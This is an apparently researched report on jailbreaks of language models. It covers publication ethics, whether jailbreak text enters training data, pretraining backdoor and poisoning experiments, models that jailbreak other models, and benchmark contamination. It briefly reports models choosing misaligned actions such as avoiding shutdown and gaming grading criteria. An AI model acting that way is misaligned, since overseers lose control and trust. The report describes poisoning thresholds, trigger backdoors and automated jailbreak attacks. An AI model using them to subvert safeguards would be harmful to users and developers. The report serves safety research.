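In its latest testing as of late 2025, UK AISI also found that basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some systems, while other systems took experts many hours to jailbreak. A published jailbreak can therefore stop working on one company's best-protected product but still work on a competitor's.

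### Whether to publish working prompts

Publishing a jailbreak prompt can speed up the defence against it. Developers watch social media, and in *Rapid Response* one example of an attack was enough to train a guard against most close variants. Publication also makes the prompt available to every developer at once, including those whose products were never tested by the researchers who found it.

Publishing jailbreak prompts also lets other people check what companies claim. Shen and colleagues could show that OpenAI's November 2023 snapshot blocked the wording of old templates because they had the templates. UK AISI could offer no such public check for ChatGPT Agent, so readers have to accept OpenAI's statement that it patched all seven attacks. Benchmark prompts raise the same need for secrecy, and some organisations withhold them too.

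The argument against publishing jailbreaks is that attackers read them too. UK AISI's jailbreak took only 10 minutes because somebody had already published the method. A developer may also be slow to respond, as OpenAI apparently was with DAN, and one company's fix doesn't protect users of another company's model.

Security researchers often report software flaws to the company privately, wait for a fix and then publish. This works less well for jailbreaks. Several developers' models may share the weakness, so there may be no single company to tell and no date on which everyone is protected. The fix may also cover only the reported wording, and publishing the prompt would then show attackers where to start looking for variants.

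Researchers can report on a jailbreak without publishing the prompt. UK AISI reports how long an attack took and which kind of request it covered, but withholds the details of its high-risk tests and often the model's name. OpenAI left information that might help attackers out of its public account of ChatGPT Agent's safeguards. Withholding these details protects against copying, but it also means outsiders cannot rerun the attack after a patch.

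Whether to publish a jailbreak prompt should depend mostly on whether attackers already have it and whether developers can still fix the affected models. If thousands of people are already sharing a jailbreak, publishing it in a paper gives attackers little and may help developers who missed it. The case for keeping a prompt private is much stronger when it is new, works on requests that could lead to mass casualties, and affects models that nobody can update.

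### Models that nobody can recall

Developers of open-weight models release the trained parameters, so anyone can download and run a copy. They can publish a safer version later, but they can't patch the copies people already have. A jailbreak that works on one of those copies will keep working on it.

Attackers often don't need a published jailbreak for an open-weight model, so publishing one may be less dangerous than this suggests. UK AISI found that people can cheaply remove a downloaded model's trained refusals and switch off any guard that came with it. A summary of Davies's talk describes open-weight models as 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. A published prompt mainly helps people who lack the skill to modify a model, or who use a copy that another company hosts.

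A more promising defence is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. UK AISI describes early evidence that removing certain harmful material from the training data can prevent a model from learning harmful skills while preserving useful ones, though it is uncertain how precise or effective the method is. If the method works, a jailbreak could still get past the model's refusals, but the model would lack the knowledge to help.

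Open-weight models also limit how long patches to closed models can protect the public. UK AISI cites estimates that open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones in late 2025. A well-protected closed model can delay wide access to a dangerous ability for roughly that long, which gives governments and companies time to prepare. After that, an attacker blocked by the closed model's safeguards could use an open model with similar abilities.

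### What companies gain from reporting fixes

Developers write their own system cards and decide which jailbreaks to mention. Even an honest company would usually fix a jailbreak before describing it, because describing it earlier would help attackers. Nearly all the published cases would then be fixed ones, whatever proportion of reported jailbreaks the company fixed. OpenAI's seven out of seven is therefore weak evidence about how often companies fix jailbreaks.

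UK AISI has less reason than a developer to overstate a product's safety, but it works with OpenAI under a voluntary agreement and relied on the company for special access. Its favourable verdict on ChatGPT Agent's safeguards also appeared in OpenAI's announcement. But UK AISI has reported that it broke every system it tested, and it did not vouch for the final version of GPT-5.5. This makes its reports of improvement more credible.

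Testers can have conflicts of interest too. Clymer and colleagues recommend that testers own no shares in the developer and earn more when their attacks succeed, because someone who benefits from a product launch has a reason not to search too hard. Outside the companies, security vendors have the opposite incentive, since they can win customers by emphasising how easily models break. People who post jailbreaks on social media also get far more attention for successes than for failed attempts.

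In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). He wrote that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models required, and that this had delayed some launches. Companies rarely have a reason to invent a weakness in their own product, so this admission is better evidence than a claim of success. But the pause doesn't show that Anthropic's existing classifiers had got worse, because a classifier can be good enough for one model and inadequate for a more capable one.

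Announcing a safety measure can also benefit a company. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that many recruits chose Anthropic for its responsible practices, and that competitors copied some of those practices after losing candidates. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's newly listed shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the essay appeared. The essay also proposed legislation and announced a separate delay of at least six weeks in training the next model, so the rise can't show what investors thought of the release pause.

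## Evidence that jailbreak text enters training data

Some developers deliberately include published jailbreaks in their post-training data, and a few have released that data publicly. The evidence that jailbreaks enter pretraining data is much weaker. Nobody appears to have published a search of a web corpus for known jailbreak prompts. The best-known claim that a model learned jailbreaks from the web concerns DeepSeek's R1 and is based on a single prompt that worked.

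### Jailbreaks in open post-training data

*Tulu 3* (2024) describes the Tülu 3 training recipe, including the number of prompts from each source. The first stage of post-training uses 939,344 prompts, and 110,983 of them (about 12%) come from three safety datasets. These datasets contain real conversations between users and chatbots, model-written jailbreaks, annotators' prompts, and harmful requests that use no jailbreak. When the developers left the safety data out, the 8-billion-parameter model's average safety score fell from 93.1 to 74.7, while most of its other scores barely changed.

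One of the three datasets, WildJailbreak, builds on jailbreaks that real users wrote. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), which introduced the dataset, compared training with and without the jailbreaks. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on only the dataset's plain requests still complied with 57.5% of the test jailbreaks. Training on the whole dataset, jailbreaks included, cut that to 1.7%. The test jailbreaks came from the same project as the training ones, so the result only shows resistance to familiar tricks.

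Jailbreak prompts can also enter training data through collections of user conversations. Tülu 3's training data includes 100,000 conversations from WildChat, and *JailbreakHunter* (2024) reports that WildChat and a similar collection of a million conversations both contain attempted jailbreaks. The Tülu 3 developers generally kept GPT-4's original answers, so the training data could include harmful answers from jailbreaks that worked on GPT-4. Leaving WildChat out raised the safety score from 93.1 to 95.2, which fits this explanation, but the change is small and could have other causes.

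Before testing their small models, Chang and colleagues compared every test prompt with every user message in a version of the Tülu 3 training mix. HarmBench's handwritten jailbreaks used 114 templates, and the researchers dropped 18 of them (about one in six) from the test because at least one prompt built from each template matched a training message. They left the training data unchanged, so their models trained on that text. Both collections could have picked up the same popular prompts from the same forum, so the overlap doesn't mean that anyone copied from HarmBench.

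### What the overlap test finds and misses

Chang and colleagues used Tülu 3's own overlap test, which looks for 8-grams (runs of eight tokens) that two texts share. A test prompt counts as a match if more than half of its tokens fall inside 8-grams it shares with a single training prompt.

A long template therefore still matches after someone puts a new request into it. It also matches after light editing. If someone changes every sixteenth token, the 15 tokens between each pair of changes still match, which is about 94% of the text. But if they change every eighth token, no run of eight survives and the test finds nothing. The test also misses full paraphrases and translations. The Tülu 3 developers also tried comparing prompts by meaning, but they found it hard to tell paraphrases from prompts that were merely similar.

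Forum users constantly rework popular jailbreaks, so the data probably contains close variants of more than 18 of the templates. The test can also overcount, since Chang and colleagues found that it sometimes matched a short harmful prompt to a harmless one, but this is less of a concern for long templates.

The Tülu 3 developers had already used the test to remove prompts that overlapped with their own safety tests. They removed 5.4% of the WildChat conversations, compared with 0.7% of WildJailbreak and 1.1% of WildGuardMix, another safety dataset. Surprisingly, ordinary chats overlapped with the safety tests more often than safety data did, perhaps because many users had pasted in the same famous jailbreaks that the test makers collected.

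A test for overlap can also be too sensitive to be useful. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), which describes a guard model, first compared runs of four characters, but this rule removed 92% to 96% of the candidate training examples. The paper then used looser rules and found, after training, that 21.3% of the prompts in Aegis-2.0, a public safety test, overlapped with the training data. At least 176 of the 1,964 prompts appeared there word for word, even though the data had been screened against Aegis-2.0 while it was being built.

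Test prompts can also enter at the end of pretraining. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) describes models that read a corpus of safety text in the last part of pretraining, and its authors checked that corpus against three public sets of harmful requests. The counts vary enormously from one test to another:

| Training data | Test prompts or templates | Overlapping |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 mix | 114 HarmBench jailbreak templates | 18 (16%) |
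| HiveTraceGuard-Pro corpus | 1,964 Aegis-2.0 prompts | 21.3% |
| Late-pretraining safety corpus | 1,000 BeaverTails prompts | 196 (19.6%) |
| Late-pretraining safety corpus | 200 XSTest prompts | 3 (1.5%) |
| Late-pretraining safety corpus | 520 AdvBench prompts | 2 (0.4%) |

Only the HarmBench row counts jailbreak templates. The last three rows count harmful requests without a jailbreak, so they show how easily safety tests leak into safety data but are weak evidence about forum prompts.

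Anthropic and OpenAI have also used reported jailbreaks to train their safeguards, but outsiders can't check without the training examples which public prompts the companies used.

### Searching the web for attack text

Researchers could feasibly search a pretraining corpus for known jailbreaks. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) describes a tool that finds exact strings in internet-scale text collections and uses it to look for benchmark questions. Some of the questions had entered the collections through blogs and papers that quoted them as examples, and published jailbreaks could easily enter the same way.

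The nearest published count is of prompt injections, which are instructions placed in a web page to manipulate an AI system that reads it. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers train on. The search covered 1.2 billion addresses and looked for 3,963 telltale phrases, such as an order to ignore earlier instructions. It found 27,860 matches, of which 12,075 were confirmed as real injections after checking. These were on 9,676 pages, or about eight in every million.

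Most of these injections were not meant to get harmful answers. Some told a crawler to output random numbers, and others were meant to improve the reputation of a product or person. Many would also never reach a model in training. In 5,408 cases the instruction was in the HTTP headers, technical information that a server sends with a page, and a developer who extracts only the readable text would discard it.

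Khodayari and colleagues rejected 15,785 matches, excluding tutorials, documentation and news articles that only discussed attacks. That suited their purpose, but the rejected matches are just as important for training data, because a tutorial that quotes an attack adds its wording to the corpus just as a page that uses it does. Google ran a similar scan of Common Crawl and reported in April 2026 that most of the simple matches were harmless, with many in research papers, educational blog posts and security articles. If jailbreaks follow the same pattern, pretraining data may contain more pages that discuss them than pages that use them.

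Common Crawl would miss many of the places where people share jailbreaks. Google notes that the crawl skips sites with login walls or rules against crawling, which excludes most social media. Reading Discord conversations normally requires a login too. *Don't Listen To Me* (2024), a study of 448 jailbreaks, reports that some GitHub repositories and blogs had posted theirs as screenshots, which the researchers had to collect by hand. A crawler is more likely to find the prompt-sharing websites and open datasets that supplied part of Shen and colleagues' collection.

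*Tricking LLMs into Disobedience* (2023) counted jailbreak terms in about 66,000 posts collected in March 2023 from two Reddit forums about ChatGPT and OpenAI. Most of the terms it found concerned DAN. The count measures how much people talked about DAN, but not how many posts contained the prompt or whether any developer trained on them.

Finding a jailbreak prompt in Common Crawl wouldn't prove that a model was trained on it, because developers filter the archive before they use it. To deal with this problem in a study of Russian propaganda, DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) looked first for the propaganda in Common Crawl and then for signs that language models had absorbed it. Nobody seems to have taken both steps for jailbreak prompts.

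A search for jailbreak prompts in training data would also need a definition of a match. For *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta searched its pretraining data for benchmark questions and counted a token as contaminated if it was part of an eight-token sequence that appeared anywhere in the corpus. In a corpus that large, ordinary phrases match by accident, and for some tests the contamination scores were too high to be informative. Meta also estimated that 52% of one question-answering test was contaminated, with virtually no effect on the model's score. Finding a jailbreak in a corpus would therefore not show that the model had learned from it.

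### What data cleaning would remove

Developers usually delete duplicates before pretraining, so a thousand identical copies of the DAN prompt might be reduced to a few. Reworded copies are more likely to survive. A tool that compares whole pages would also keep both copies of a template that appears on two otherwise different pages.

Many developers filter out toxic text as well. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, expect toxicity filters to catch some harmful conversations and miss others. They note that the developers of OLMo, an open model, didn't apply toxicity filtering to Wikipedia. Toxicity filters are probably better at removing transcripts of successful jailbreaks, which include the harmful answer, than templates with a gap for the request, which may contain nothing offensive. The training data would then still contain the wording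 of attacks, but fewer examples of them working.

Some pipelines also remove text to which a language model assigns very low probability. This filter could remove the random-looking strings that automated methods such as GCG produce, but a role-play prompt in fluent English would easily pass.

### The DeepSeek R1 claim

In February 2025, the AI bug bounty programme 0DIN published *Poison in the Pipeline* (Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, 2025). The article describes a short prompt that made DeepSeek's R1 drop its restrictions without using the internet. The prompt mentioned Pliny, a well-known jailbreaker with a public GitHub repository of jailbreaks for more than 25 models. The article concludes that DeepSeek had trained R1 on that repository and calls this a real case of data poisoning, which means corrupting a model's training data on purpose.

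The story is partly plausible. GitHub is an obvious source of training text, and the timing matched a July 2024 prediction that planted text would take about six months to affect new models. But any text public in mid-2024 would fit that timing equally well.

Figueroa and Pliny didn't inspect any of DeepSeek's training data. The article's "Confirmation" section cites Figueroa's own post on X and the fact that the prompt worked. The prompt's success would be better evidence if R1 had been hard to jailbreak. In the same weeks, *Researchers say they had a '100% attack success rate' on jailbreak attempts* (Dyos, 2025) reported that researchers had succeeded in every attempt against DeepSeek. Fortune (2025) reported that the security company Kela had jailbroken R1 with an "evil" persona, an old and well-known technique.

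Suppose the prompt had a 95% chance of working on a model that had learned from the repository and an 80% chance on one that hadn't. If the two cases were equally likely beforehand, one success would raise the probability that the model had learned from the repository to only about 54%.

The article reports no control prompts. One control would be to replace Pliny's name with an invented one and run both versions many times. If the invented name worked just as well, the result would not depend on what R1 had learned about Pliny. Even if only the real name worked, R1 might have learned Pliny's reputation from news stories and social media posts and imitated a jailbroken model, without having been trained on any jailbreaks from the repository.

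A more direct test would give R1 the beginning of an obscure passage from the repository and check whether it reproduces the rest word for word. A match would be hard to explain unless the passage was in R1's training data. Failure to reproduce it would be little evidence that the passage was absent, because models don't memorise most of their training data.

Both parties also had something to gain, since Pliny wrote the jailbreaks that had supposedly changed the model and 0DIN's article advertises its security scanner. The demonstration is very weak evidence that DeepSeek trained on the repository, though it may well have done so.

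### A similar jailbreak that used web search

Around the same time, Pliny used an 11-word prompt to make Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max recite obscene song lyrics. According to The Stack, a technology news site, Pliny said the model had used its search tool to find instructions Pliny had put online months earlier. Some observers called this poisoned training data, although Pliny hadn't used the term. Vitaly Simonovich, a researcher at the security company Cato Networks, called it indirect prompt injection but said it could become data poisoning if a model were trained on the same repositories.

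The two cases look almost identical to a user, because in both the model drops its restrictions after a short prompt that leads back to Pliny's work. Turning search off is a simple way to distinguish them. Figueroa and Pliny say that the R1 prompt worked without a live connection, which would rule out search. But R1 could still have been easy to jailbreak, or have been trained on text about Pliny rather than on his jailbreaks.

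### Experiments that plant a trigger

Researchers can avoid the uncertainty about R1 by planting text in their own models' training data. Most such experiments create a backdoor. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023) explains that an ordinary jailbreak works on a finished model, whereas a backdoor requires someone to add a secret trigger to the training data so that the model learns to associate the trigger with some behaviour.

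Zhang and colleagues tested whether a backdoor planted in pretraining would survive safety training. They pretrained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, and poisoned 0.1% of the text. For the jailbreak backdoor, the poisoned text contained conversations in which a user asked a harmful question followed by the backdoor's trigger, and the assistant answered. They then trained the models to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests.

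The jailbreak trigger didn't measurably survive. Poisoned models prompted with it showed no consistent sign of being less safe than clean ones. Three other attacks did survive: a trigger that made the model produce gibberish, a trigger that made it repeat its private instructions, and a set of false or biased comparisons that needed no trigger. The gibberish trigger worked even when only 0.001% of the training text was poisoned.

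The jailbreak trigger still had some effect, since the models often produced incoherent text in response to it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models may not have been capable enough to answer harmful requests coherently. The models were trained on only about 5% of the text in a full OLMo training run. A larger, fully trained model might therefore retain a jailbreak trigger that these models lost.

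In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to create a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish after a trigger, but 100 weren't. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. The number of documents mattered far more than their share of the data, so a bigger corpus gave no extra protection.

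Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents could plant a trigger that makes a model produce gibberish, but they measured this without any safety training afterwards. They created a trigger for harmful answers only by fine-tuning models that had already finished pretraining, so they didn't test whether 250 web pages can plant a jailbreak. Zhang and colleagues tried to plant a jailbreak trigger with about 100 million tokens of poisoned text, roughly 240 times as much as the 250 documents contained, and it failed.

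Further training on clean text can weaken a backdoor. Souly and colleagues trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German when a trigger appeared. As they continued pretraining on clean text, the trigger slowly became less reliable.

But *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that clean data can also strengthen a backdoor if the model trains on it alongside the poisoned data. The researchers instructed a model to speak German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to prompts containing the name Michael. A copy of the original model trained only on these lists never answered ordinary questions in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the same model had written without the German instruction, in reply to prompts that didn't contain the name. A copy trained on both sets answered in German 72% of the time when a question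 mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't.

Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression. In a stripped-down version, the strength of the learned behaviour is

$$y = w_{\text{task}}\,x_{\text{task}} + w_{\text{trigger}}\,x_{\text{trigger}}$$

where each $x$ is 1 if that feature is in the prompt and 0 if it isn't. Every poisoned example contains both the task (continuing a list) and the trigger (the name), so the data can't show which of them goes with German, and training tends to favour the task. An ordinary question that mentions Michael doesn't involve the task, so the model answers in English. The clean examples contain the task without the name or the German influence. They push $w_{\text{task}}$ towards zero, so the trigger has to account for the behaviour instead.

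The effect also appeared with examples of a model gaming its grading criteria under an instruction to care only about passing. Training on these examples alone left the rate of misaligned answers under that instruction at about 7%, similar to the untrained model. When they made up 20% of a mixture with clean examples, the rate rose to 15.7%.

A developer could therefore test a batch of scraped jailbreak transcripts by itself, find nothing wrong and still get a backdoor after mixing it with normal data. However, Clarke and colleagues' language models had at most 8 billion parameters, and the experiments used only fine-tuning. The effect depends on a trigger that appears in the poisoned examples but not in the clean data. The effect disappeared when the researchers removed the name from the German examples.

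### Why a public jailbreak is not a planted trigger

Someone who plants a trigger repeats the same secret string and always follows it with the same behaviour. Copies of DAN on the web vary much more, both in their wording and in the replies that follow. Developers can also read DAN and write refusals for it, which they can't do for a trigger they don't know about.

Public jailbreak transcripts can accidentally resemble the data used to train a backdoor. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned models on data in which harmful questions were answered if they contained a trigger and refused if they didn't. A corpus with many successful DAN transcripts and many refusals of plain requests would contain the same pattern. Nobody has measured whether any real corpus has enough of these transcripts to have an effect.

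Ordinary copying seems unlikely to have such an effect, judging by the quantities in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. If each of the 1,405 jailbreaks in Shen and colleagues' collection were 500 tokens long, matching the poison in that experiment would take about 140 copies of the whole collection. The experiment's training run was far smaller than a commercial one, and even that much consistent, deliberate poison didn't produce a jailbreak that survived safety training. Souly and colleagues' results are a reason for caution, because they show that a small amount of text can be enough to produce a simpler behaviour.

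Zhang and colleagues propose that developers add harmless triggers to large training runs, in varying amounts, and check which ones still work after training. A developer could add an invented jailbreak template in the same way, with some copies as messy as forum posts. That would test the effect of scattered public copies at a larger scale than any of these pretraining experiments.

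## Whether models learn to attack from published jailbreaks

If public jailbreak prompts and papers end up in a language model's training data, the model could get better at writing jailbreaks against other models, better at resisting them, or both. A clean test would train two models that differ only in whether their data included jailbreak text, then have both attack the same target with the same instructions and face the same attacks. Nobody appears to have published such a test, so most of the evidence is indirect.

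### Models that jailbreak other models

*Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents* (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, 2025) tested whether four reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, could get harmful answers from nine widely used models. The attackers were DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3 Mini and Qwen3 235B, and the targets included GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. Each attacker had one ten-turn conversation with each target about each of 70 harmful requests, for a total of 2,520. Nobody guided the attackers during the conversations.

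The paper reports an overall success rate of 97.14%, or 68 of the 70 requests. But a request counted as a success if any of the 36 attacker-target pairs got the most harmful grade of answer. If every conversation had an independent 10% chance of success, 36 of them would produce at least one success on about 98% of requests. The results for individual models varied much more:

| Model | Role | Requests with at least one success |
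|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Attacker, against any of nine targets | 90% |
| Grok 3 Mini | Attacker, against any of nine targets | 87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Attacker, against any of nine targets | 71% |
| Qwen3 235B | Attacker, against any of nine targets | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Target, from any of four attackers | 90% |
| GPT-4o | Target, from any of four attackers | 61% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Target, from any of four attackers | 3% |

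When the researchers sent the requests directly, no target gave answers graded most harmful to more than about 4% of them. The conversations therefore seem to have made a large difference, although each target replied 40 times per request in the main test and only once in this control.

The study can't show where the attackers' skill came from. Their instructions included approaches to try, and Hagendorff and colleagues found that the attackers mostly kept to these. But the instructions weren't enough by themselves, since Qwen3 235B received the same ones and often gave away its plan, or got confused and tried to prevent the jailbreak. *Reflections and Fragments* (2026), a later study of models that attack each other, describes an untrained DeepSeek attacker that often just copied the original request. A model can be a poor attacker because it handles the role badly, even if it knows a lot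 about jailbreaks.

### Three explanations and their predictions

An attacking model might remember jailbreaks from its training data. It might instead work out an attack using a general ability to plan and persuade, or it might rely on material from its instructions or a web search. All three could contribute, but they predict different results in two experiments:

| Explanation | Model whose training ended before an attack came out | Model trained without jailbreak literature |
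|---|---|---|
| Memory of published attacks | Can't use the new attack, but may know older ones | Attacks much less well |
| General ability | May find the same attack or another that works | Attacks about as well |
| Supplied material | Can use the attack once someone supplies it | Attacks about as well with the material, but poorly without it |

In both experiments, the attacker would need to work without web search and with instructions that describe no attack methods. Otherwise, the search results or instructions could supply methods missing from its training. The experiment with training dates has a further difficulty. New attacks often rework old ones, so a model might already have learned parts of an attack published after its training ended.

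### More capable models attack better

Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, tested more than 600 pairs of attacker and target models on 50 harmful requests. They first gave the attackers a small amount of extra training to remove their refusals, so that no model would do badly just because it declined to take part. The attackers' average success rose almost linearly with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam in many subjects (correlation above 0.84).

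Scores in social-science subjects, including psychology, predicted attack success better than scores in science and engineering. The researchers speculate that good attackers may rely on psychological insight and persuasion, but they acknowledge that exam questions don't measure persuasion directly.

These results fit the general-ability explanation but don't rule out the other two. More capable models have often trained on more text, which probably includes more about jailbreaks. They also tend to follow instructions better, and every attacker in the experiment received a published attack method in its instructions. To separate the effects of ability and memory, researchers would need attackers with similar exam scores but different exposure to jailbreak text.

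Hagendorff and colleagues warn that each new generation of reasoning models could weaken the safeguards of earlier models. The data from Panfilov and colleagues support that concern for old models that are still in use. But more capable targets were generally harder to jailbreak, and an attacker's success rate fell quickly once the target's exam score exceeded the attacker's. An attacker could therefore do worse against next year's models even if its own ability hadn't declined.

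### Attacks newer than the model

No study appears to have compared attackers whose training ended before a particular attack was published with attackers whose training ended after, while ruling out search and supplied methods. But some results show what models can do with attacks they haven't seen in training. Panfilov and colleagues ran PAIR, a method published in October 2023, with Vicuna-7B, a model released earlier that year. Vicuna couldn't have learned about PAIR in training, so it had to rely on its instructions.

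*Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) provides more evidence that supplied material can be enough. In its system, language models read jailbreak papers and turn the methods into tests that researchers can run. The system reproduced 30 attacks from 26 papers, using only the paper's text for eight of the attacks. Its success rates differed from the published ones by an average of 5.7 percentage points, but the higher and lower results mostly cancelled out, leaving a net average difference of +0.26 points.

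If the system depended on memory, it should have reproduced newer attacks less accurately. The papers date from October 2023 to December 2025. The average gap in the published results was about 6 points for the 12 attacks from August 2025 onwards and about 5.5 points for the 18 older ones. This is only a rough test, because some of the 12 might have come out before the models' training ended. But the three main models behind the system were all available by November 2025, so at least the December attack must have been new to them.

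Removing jailbreak papers from a model's training data would therefore not stop it from using a paper that somebody gives it later, and inspecting the model's parameters would not necessarily reveal this ability. However, Fang and colleagues tested only whether models could reproduce a method from a description, which is easier than inventing one.

Models can also find attacks that nobody has published. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained to attack other models, mainly through prompt injections. The attacker tries an attack on a defending model, revises it based on the result, and eventually submits a final version. Training rewards the attacker if that version works, and rewards the defender if it resists the attack and completes its original task.

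Early in training, GPT-Red produced simple orders to ignore previous instructions, a well-known attack. Later it developed a more complex type of attack that was new when OpenAI's researchers discovered it, although another group found it independently around the same time. GPT-Red's skill is therefore unlikely to come entirely from memory of published attacks.

GPT-Red also gained skill through practice, which the three explanations leave out. OpenAI trained it with about as much computing as it used for the reinforcement-learning stage of its recent GPT-5 models. GPT-Red started as a copy of GPT-5.5, which already did about as well as human testers when it wrote a single attack without access to the target. In a separate test of ten tasks, GPT-5.5 did about as well as GPT-Red on the easy ones but stalled on the harder ones. GPT-Red apparently got a good start from GPT-5.5's general ability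 and whatever GPT-5.5 had learned from its training data, then improved with practice.

### Models trained on filtered text

The study closest to the removal experiment measured how often models chose misaligned actions, not how well they attack. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on different versions of the same web text. For one version, they filtered out most discussion of AI, including stories about evil machines. The filtering affected 9.3% of the pretraining data. They then gave the models scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as avoiding shutdown. Before post-training, the model trained on unfiltered text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, compared with 31% for the model trained on filtered text.

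Text about AI can evidently affect what a model tends to do. But choosing between two written options requires no skill at jailbreaking, and the filter removed far more than jailbreak text. Post-training then returned some jailbreaks to the training data, because its safety data included WildJailbreak.

Tice and colleagues have published their models, so other researchers could have the filtered and unfiltered versions from before post-training attack the same target. The models are so small, though, that both might attack too poorly to show a difference.

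Exposure to bad examples might even help safety training. The researchers trained another model on extra documents about misaligned AI, and its rate of misaligned choices before post-training rose to 51%. But after the same post-training as the others, it made fewer misaligned choices than the model trained on ordinary text, possibly because post-training can correct a behaviour more easily once the model has learned it clearly. Jailbreak transcripts might have a similar effect, but nobody seems to have tested this.

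In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), models trained without text about certain biological dangers could still use that information when it was supplied in a conversation. If the same is true of attack methods, filtering them out of training data would keep a model from learning them in training, but it could still use a method it is given.

The paper also compared two small models, one of which was trained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text. The filtered model seemed more vulnerable to attacks that put examples of harmful answers in the prompt. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that filtering may have basic limits as a safeguard against behaviour that doesn't require precise information. Persuading another model may be closer to that kind of behaviour than to a technical procedure in biology. If so, removing jailbreak text could leave much of a model's attacking ability intact. It might even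 make the model easier to attack.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of training on jailbreak literature. We therefore don't know what caused the attacking skill that Hagendorff and colleagues observed, although the instructions clearly supplied some of the methods.

### What the same knowledge does for defence

Much more is known about the defensive use of published jailbreaks than about the offensive use. Researchers have repeatedly trained models to refuse known jailbreaks and tested them before and after, as in the experiments with WildJailbreak and consistency training. No one appears to have added published jailbreaks to a model's training data, or removed them, and then measured how well the model attacked. This is a little surprising, because *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found considerably more research on attack methods than on defences. But the attack studies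 usually test whether an attack works, not how the attacking model acquired its skill.

A model can learn to attack and defend at the same time, without a fixed collection of jailbreaks. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained one model in both roles. The attacker rewrites a request to make it harder to handle correctly, the defender answers the rewritten request, and a separate classifier scores the result. Some of the requests are harmless, so the defender can't score well by refusing everything.

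In its simplest form, the game is

$$\min_{\pi_A}\max_{\pi_D}\ \mathbb{E}\left[r(y_A,y_D)\right]$$

Here $\pi_A$ is the attacker's strategy and $\pi_D$ is the defender's. The score $r$ depends on the attacker's prompt $y_A$ and the defender's answer $y_D$. A harmful answer scores below zero and a plain refusal scores zero. At equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone. If some prompt got a harmful answer, the attacker would use it, and the defender would then do better by refusing. So no prompt gets a harmful answer at equilibrium.

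In practice, training is unlikely to reach an exact equilibrium, and the guarantee covers only what the scoring system classifies as harmful. The method still cut attack success by up to 95% on models that already had safety training. It also protected models better than training them only as defenders against a fixed set of attacks.

In *Reflections and Fragments*, attackers trained this way did better against the original models, and the trained defenders resisted the original attackers better, with lower jailbreak rates for nearly every type of harmful request. But the models practised on attacks they had generated themselves, so the results don't show how much published jailbreaks contributed.

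OpenAI used attacks from GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6. When GPT-Red then attacked the finished model in scenarios not used in training, it succeeded less than 4% of the time. GPT-5.6 also resisted every human-written attack from a 2025 prompt-injection competition, after researchers corrected one grading error. The competition is the more independent test, because GPT-5.6 had been trained on GPT-Red's attacks. But the competition's attacks were all static and written against older models.

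## Public jailbreaks in safety benchmarks

A model or guard can do well on a public test set and still be easy to jailbreak. Its developer may have trained it on the test prompts or close copies of them, and only this is contamination in the strict sense. The developer may instead have trained it on other prompts in the same style, so that it resists role-plays like DAN but not less familiar approaches. Or the test prompts may be so openly harmful that almost any filter would catch them. In all three cases the public score will be higher than the score on new prompts, so a gap between the two doesn't show the cause.

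Sometimes a developer publishes enough to show whether benchmark prompts were used in training. *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2*, from the security company Protect AI, lists public datasets used to train a detector of malicious prompts. They include part of XSTest and jackhhao, a set of labelled jailbreaks named after the account that uploaded it. Testing the detector on that material will therefore give a contaminated score.

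Training on public test prompts is acceptable if the developer tests on others, as Irpan and colleagues did after training on HarmBench requests. It becomes a problem when someone else runs HarmBench on such a model without knowing how it was trained. Chang and colleagues could find HarmBench templates in Tülu 3's training data only because its developers had released it.

### Ten guard models on public and new prompts

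*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten openly available guard models on 1,445 prompts, all public except 145 written for the study. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate guard overall, classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest gap, 6.5 percentage points. Young suggests that some guards may have trained on the public prompts, but acknowledges that the results can't prove it.

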